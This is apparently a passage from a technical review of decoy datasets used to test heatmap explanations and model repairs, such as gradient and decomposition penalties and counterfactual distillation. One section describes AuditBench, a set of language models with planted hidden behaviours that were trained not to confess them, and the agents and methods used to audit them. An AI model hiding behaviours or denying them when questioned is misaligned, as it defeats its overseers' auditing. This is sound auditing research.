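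A red square is an easy case, because anyone who looked through the training photographs would notice it without a heatmap. The method would be more valuable for a cue like "movie", which looks normal in any single example. Testing a control network trained with red squares on both animals would also help. If the heatmap highlighted the squares there too, it might be responding to their bright colour.

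### Planted behaviours in language models

More recently, *AuditBench* (2026) applied the idea to large language models. It is a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, many of which were trained further not to admit to them. The collection comes close to the shared set of buggy models that Idahl and colleagues had called for, but the bugs are different. A decoy leads a classifier to the right answer for the wrong reason, whereas these models do something their users don't want, often only in certain situations, which makes them more like models with backdoors.

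The team also built an AI agent that investigates a model with a choice of tools. It did best with tools that use only the model's inputs and outputs, especially those that have other language models write varied prompts for that model. Tools that examine the model's internal workings sometimes helped, but some tools that performed well on their own did not improve the agent's results, much as people failed to use the information in SHAP explanations.

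Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. A detection rate measured on only one kind of model could therefore be misleading.

Testers also need to check that the models show the behaviours they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before testing its own detection method on them. Under a criterion set in advance, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The other six may still show their behaviour less often or with different prompts,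 but an auditor who found nothing in them might have been right, and a benchmark that counted this as a failure would underestimate the auditor. The method succeeded on all seven models that passed, but this result applies only to models with clear and frequent behaviours.

### From conspicuous decoys to natural ones

Heatmaps are well suited to revealing a hospital tag, because the tag occupies a small area and anyone can see that it has nothing to do with bone age. Some natural cues are just as conspicuous, such as the colour charts beside benign skin lesions, which heatmaps did reveal. For such cues, a method's success on planted tags is relevant evidence, but the examiner still has to look at images that contain the cue.

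Finding a planted tag is much weaker evidence that an explanation method will reveal cues that have no clear location or that look relevant. A heatmap shows where a model is sensitive, but not which property of that area it uses. If a network relies on background blur, even an accurate map will only highlight the background, and an examiner may conclude that the network recognises landscapes. A highlighted chest drain could look medically sensible to anyone who doesn't know that it is there because of treatment. Planted tags don't test whether an examiner can name the property a model uses or has the expertise to recognise it as a false cue.

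Decoy models are also unusually simple. The 2022 team accepted only models that followed the decoy in more than 85% of cases. A model trained on natural data may instead combine several weak cues with the intended features, in which case its heatmap would spread over many areas and none would stand out.

Failure on a conspicuous decoy is more informative. If a method can't distinguish a model that relies on a hospital tag from one that ignores it, there is little reason to trust it on subtler cues. Even so, results don't always get worse as cues become more complicated. For BERT, gradient times input had a precision of 0.29 on a single planted token and 0.58 on a token in context, although in the second case finding just one of the two tokens already gives a precision of 0.5.

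Researchers could narrow the gap by making a series of decoys instead of a single bright tag. For example, they could fade the hospital tag in steps or plant it in a smaller share of the images, and check separately whether each model relies on it. At each step, they would compare the method's scores on the decoy model and the control. The point where the scores become indistinguishable would show how faint or rare a cue the method can detect.

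## Testing whether a repair removes the reliance

Researchers also use decoy datasets to test repairs. If a repair works, the network should do about as well as a control model when the decoy is random or points to the wrong label. Some repairs change a network's explanations much more than its answers, so a cleaner heatmap isn't enough evidence that a repair worked.

### The gradient penalty, term by term

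The explanation penalty that Ross and colleagues devised is an extra term in the training loss. It needs a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if input value d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. For Decoy-MNIST, the mask marks the 16 pixels of the grey patch. The full loss is

`L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²`

- The cross-entropy, `−y_nk log ŷ_nk`, rewards right answers. Here y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class of example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives that class.
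- The explanation penalty is the squared term with λ₁ in front. The derivative measures how far the log probabilities, added up over the classes, would move if one pixel changed slightly. Multiplying by A leaves only the marked pixels.
- The last term is weight decay on the weights θ.

The logarithms matter because a penalty on the plain probability would almost vanish once the network was confident, even if the patch was what made it confident. In a two-class task where the network's answer depends on one score z, and p is the probability of the first class, the gradient of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), or about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, or −0.98 at the same point.

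Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients in irrelevant places instead of enlarging them in relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a pen stroke should be. With the patches marked as irrelevant, accuracy on the randomised Decoy-MNIST test set rose from 55% to 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST.

The method can work with masks for only some of the images. In the small coloured images with two valid rules, marking the corners in about 1,000 examples (5% of the data) made the network switch to the top-row rule. Fifty marked examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

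The team also tried a version without human masks. They trained a network, marked the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and trained a new network with a penalty on those pixels. On Decoy-MNIST, one round restored normal accuracy because the marked pixels included the patch. After several rounds, some networks started using the patches again. An expert still has to choose the network with the best reasons, so this version depends on explanations that people can judge.

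### The trap in tuning the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. This fails if the validation images contain the same decoy as the training images. Matching patches raised the unrepaired network's training accuracy above what it reached on ordinary digits. They would probably raise its validation accuracy too, and the developer would conclude that no penalty worked best.

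Ross and colleagues recommend ignoring validation accuracy and raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about equal. If the cross-entropy starts at 0.5 and the squared gradients come to 0.0005, λ₁ should be about 1,000, the value they used in most experiments. In their tests, accuracy was highest when the two terms were about equal, and setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference. If λ₁ is much larger than that, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network's predictions end up no better than guesses.

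The builder of a decoy dataset can more easily tune the penalty on validation images with random decoys. But a developer who doesn't know about a false cue can't make such images, so a repair tuned this way may look better than it would in practice. Rieger and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10,000 and chose among them using a validation set, but they don't say whether the decoy still predicted the label in that set.

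A few exceptions in the validation data don't solve the problem either. In most of the datasets Delzer and Bender used, the validation set had 200 images, and each group in which the false cue pointed the wrong way had only two. One image therefore changed that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. They blame this for some odd results. On one dataset, Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups on which a network performs worst, reached an average of 56.3% with correct group labels. It averaged 59.6% with labels they had estimated by hand-picking clusters of similar heatmaps, although only 20% of the labels in one small group were right.

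### Penalising what a group of pixels contributes

Input gradients treat each pixel separately. Rieger and colleagues wanted to penalise the contribution of a whole group of pixels or words, so they used a method called contextual decomposition. It splits the network's output scores into two parts,

`g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)`

where β(x) is the contribution of the chosen group and γ(x) is everything else. The calculation starts at the input and carries both parts through each layer of the network. The loss then becomes

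`L = Σ_i Σ_c −y_ic log f(x_i)_c + λ Σ_i Σ_S ‖β(x_i,S) − e_i,S‖₁`

The first term is again the cross-entropy. In the second, S is a group of features in example i, e is the importance the user wants S to have (zero for a decoy), and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences.

Choosing the groups allows instructions that a mask can't express. For ColorMNIST, the penalty set the target to zero for a sample of single pixels and didn't apply to larger groups.

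They also argue that their decomposition penalty takes less computation than a gradient penalty, which requires the gradient of a gradient during training. On Decoy-MNIST, however, their penalty was slower. One pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with the decomposition penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with neither. Their penalty does save computation when most of a large network is frozen and only the last layers are trained.

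The table shows test accuracy in per cent after training with each penalty. Expected gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that uses many training images as starting points instead of one neutral input.

| Dataset | No penalty | Gradient | Decomposition | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 31.0 | 10.0 |
| Reviews with "text" and "video" | 56.6 | not tested | 75.4 | not tested |
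| Reviews with swapped articles | 57.8 | not tested | 68.2 | not tested |
| Reviews with swapped pronouns (only sentences containing them) | 64.2 | not tested | 78.0 | not tested |

All three penalties repair Decoy-MNIST, but none comes close to repairing ColorMNIST. Even the 10.0% accuracy with expected gradients is not a useful improvement, because the network reached it only when the penalty was strong enough to make it predict the same class for every image.

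The difference comes from where the decoys are. A network can reduce its weights on the corner pixels to almost zero without losing information about the pen strokes, but in ColorMNIST it can't ignore any pixel without losing some of that information. Testing a repair only on corner patches will therefore overstate how well it works.

The 31.0% accuracy may mean that the network still relies on colour. The test colours always point to a wrong digit, so if the network recognises shapes with 96% accuracy whenever it uses them, colour still decides about two-thirds of its answers. But the penalty may also have made the network worse at recognising shapes. Testing it on the original colours would help to separate these explanations, because it would score far higher there only if it still relied on colour.

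The results for reviews are hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the accuracy of a network trained on the original sentences. The repaired network for "text" and "video" reaches 75.4%, so at least that much is possible, and the repaired network for articles is seven points lower. Few test sentences contain pronouns, so the gain of almost 14 points for pronouns probably corresponds to only about five sentences.

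On the ISIC skin images, the gradient penalty lowered the AUC on images without patches from 0.87 to 0.75, while the decomposition penalty raised it to 0.89. The comparison may be unfair to the gradient penalty, because memory limits forced the team to use small batches for it and prevented a wide search for good settings. A test without patches also can't show whether a network has stopped relying on them. The team noticed that rulers appeared in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, and that the networks used this cue both with and without the penalty, which does nothing about false cues that nobody has marked.

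### Clothes instead of digits, and masks that mark the wrong place

Friedrich and colleagues compared six repairs on Decoy-MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST. Four penalise different kinds of explanation, one rewards the network when its Grad-CAM map highlights the object, and one adds copies of the training images with the marked region altered. The last column shows how many points each repair gained or lost on Decoy Fashion-MNIST when the masks marked arbitrary places instead of the patch.

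| Repair | Digits, accuracy (%) | Clothes, accuracy (%) | Clothes, change with arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 58.3 | |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | +7.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | −37.3 |
| Decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | +12.2 |
| Reward for highlighting the object | 96.6 | 58.2 | −3.2 |
| Altered copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | −1.2 |
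| Trained without the decoy | 98.8 | 89.1 | |

On digits, the repairs score within three points of one another, so the test hardly distinguishes them. On clothes with the same patch, they range from complete success to no effect. The decoy's position therefore only partly explains why Decoy-MNIST is easy to repair. The digits are also so simple that a network does well once anything discourages use of the patch.

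The 76.7% for the decomposition penalty doesn't necessarily mean that the network kept using the patch. The network reached only 89.8% accuracy on its training images, even though the patches in them revealed the correct label. The network trained without patches reached 98.7% on its own training images. The penalty may have made it harder for the network to learn anything, including the clothes.

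Arbitrary masks serve as a control. If a repair works because the masks show the network where the decoy is, it shouldn't help when the masks are arbitrary. The gradient penalty passes this test on clothes, where it gained 31.1 points with correct masks and 1.4 with arbitrary ones. The decomposition penalty fails it on digits, where it gained 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones.

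Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the decomposition penalty may not be reliable. One possible explanation is that the penalty discourages the network from relying on any small group of pixels, such as a grey patch, wherever the mask is. This may also account for some of the 37 points that Rieger and colleagues gained on Decoy-MNIST, but they didn't try arbitrary masks.

Masks that covered only part of the patch mainly reduced the benefit of the altered copies. Their gain on clothes fell from 29.4 points to 3.4, because the new images still contained the rest of the patch. The gradient penalty's gain fell only from 31.1 points to 24.2. This matters in practice because people who mark false cues by hand will miss some of the pixels.

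### When the heatmap improves more than the behaviour

A penalty on explanations directly rewards better explanations, so the heatmaps should improve. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of each explanation fell on the patch. On the clothing images, the gradient penalty reduced this share from 25.0% to zero for input gradients, which it penalizes directly, but only from 57.6% to 27.4% for LIME. The network's accuracy had returned to normal, so LIME probably overstated how much the network still relied on the patch. On the ISIC images, the Grad-CAM penalty lowered the Grad-CAM score for the coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, and test accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The team took the lower score as evidence that the repair had worked, but it could equally come from a network that had only learned to produce better maps.

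Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this possibility directly. They pasted clothes from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and added a coloured patch in the corner, a background whose subject depended on the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. Each cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then trained networks with four additions to the loss, all based on a mask of the object:

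- Sufficiency: the network also has to classify a version of the image that shows only the object.
- Uncertainty: when the object is covered, the network should give every class the same probability.
- Invariance: the network pays a penalty for the share of its input gradients that falls outside the object.
- Alignment: the gradient map should resemble the mask.

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the training images, whereas invariance and alignment act on the network's explanations. Changing the images raised accuracy on test images with random cues by up to 4.8 points on average, mostly because of sufficiency. Acting on the explanations raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but increased the share of the explanation that fell on the object by up to 14 points.

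To see whether the networks relied on the object or the cue, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on each alone and subtracted the cue-only accuracy from the object-only accuracy. Sufficiency shifted this difference most clearly towards the object, especially for patches and for backgrounds that matched the label 95% of the time. All the methods had weaker and less consistent effects for the tint. Isolating the object removes a patch or a background, but a tinted shirt stays tinted, as in ColorMNIST.

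The small effect of invariance on behaviour is puzzling, because the gradient penalty worked so well for Friedrich and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that invariance penalises the share of the gradients that falls outside the object, not their size. Suppose the gradients on the object add up to 70 and those outside it to 30. Training could raise the object's total to 270 and leave the rest at 30, which would reduce the outside share from 30% to 10%. The heatmap would look much better, but the network would be just as sensitive to the patch as before. The original gradient penalty doesn't have this problem, because it penalises the size of the gradients on the patch regardless of the gradients elsewhere.

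The penalty may also have been too weak. Dembinsky and colleagues tried strengths up to 1 and report that the invariance term was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. The rule of matching the terms allows a difference of at most a factor of ten.

It is also unclear how they chose the strength. According to the main text, they picked the value with the highest accuracy on the test images with random cues, but the appendix says they tuned it on the validation set. If the main text is right, all the accuracy gains are somewhat inflated, which matters for a gain as small as 1.6 points.

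Dembinsky and colleagues also checked whether the explanations still described the networks correctly, by removing pixels in order of importance and recording when the network's answer changed. For the 95% patch, combining all four methods improved accuracy, use of the object and the heatmaps, but the explanations became worse at predicting which pixels mattered. They suggest that the heatmaps had moved further towards the object than the network's behaviour had, so the heatmaps would make the repair look more complete than it was.

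### Repairing a network that already relies on the decoy

Most of these experiments apply the penalty from the start of training, so they test whether it can prevent a network from learning the decoy, not whether it can remove the reliance from a trained network. Friedrich and colleagues tested removal by training networks normally for 50 epochs before switching the repairs on. The gradient penalty worked after a sudden drop in accuracy. The decomposition and influence-function penalties did not restore accuracy, though different settings might have helped.

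Delzer and Bender also repaired networks that had already learned a false cue. Most of their training sets had only 800 images, and as few as eight in each group where the cue pointed the wrong way. They didn't test the original gradient penalty, but one of their methods, RR-ClArC, applies the same idea inside the network. It adds

`(∇_a [m · f(a)] · v)²`

to the loss, where a is the network's internal representation of an image, f(a) is the output calculated from it, and m sets which classes to correct. The vector v is the direction in which the representation moves when the false cue is present. The builder can estimate it by comparing images of the same class with and without the cue, so nobody has to mark pixels, and the method can be applied to cues that overlap with the object.

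Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) repairs a network by adding altered images to its training data. A generator alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher decides whether the object itself now belongs to the other class. If it doesn't, the network must have responded to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

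The table compares these two methods with retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set. Accuracies are averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, so a network that used only the cue would score about 50% in the first two rows.

| Task and false cue | Before repair | Last layer retrained | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
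| Smiling or not; opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond or not; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue samples; colour cast, with each class mostly from its own hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue samples; colour cast, with only the cancer images mostly from one hospital | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

Retraining the last layer often did little because the balanced set usually had only 32 images, most of which the network had already memorised. It still did best on the tissue samples in the last row, where almost all the cancer images but only half of the healthy ones came from the same hospital. RR-ClArC and CFKD brought no improvement there. When almost all the healthy images came from the other hospital, both methods raised the average by more than 20 points, while retraining the last layer raised it by only eight.

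CFKD had the best results overall, but Delzer and Bender replaced the human teacher with a second network trained on data without the false correlation. A developer would need a person to judge thousands of altered images and recognise smiles correctly whatever the watermark looked like. The repair was still incomplete. After CFKD, the smile network's accuracy averaged 79.6%, but it was only 51.2% for the worst combination of expression and watermark.
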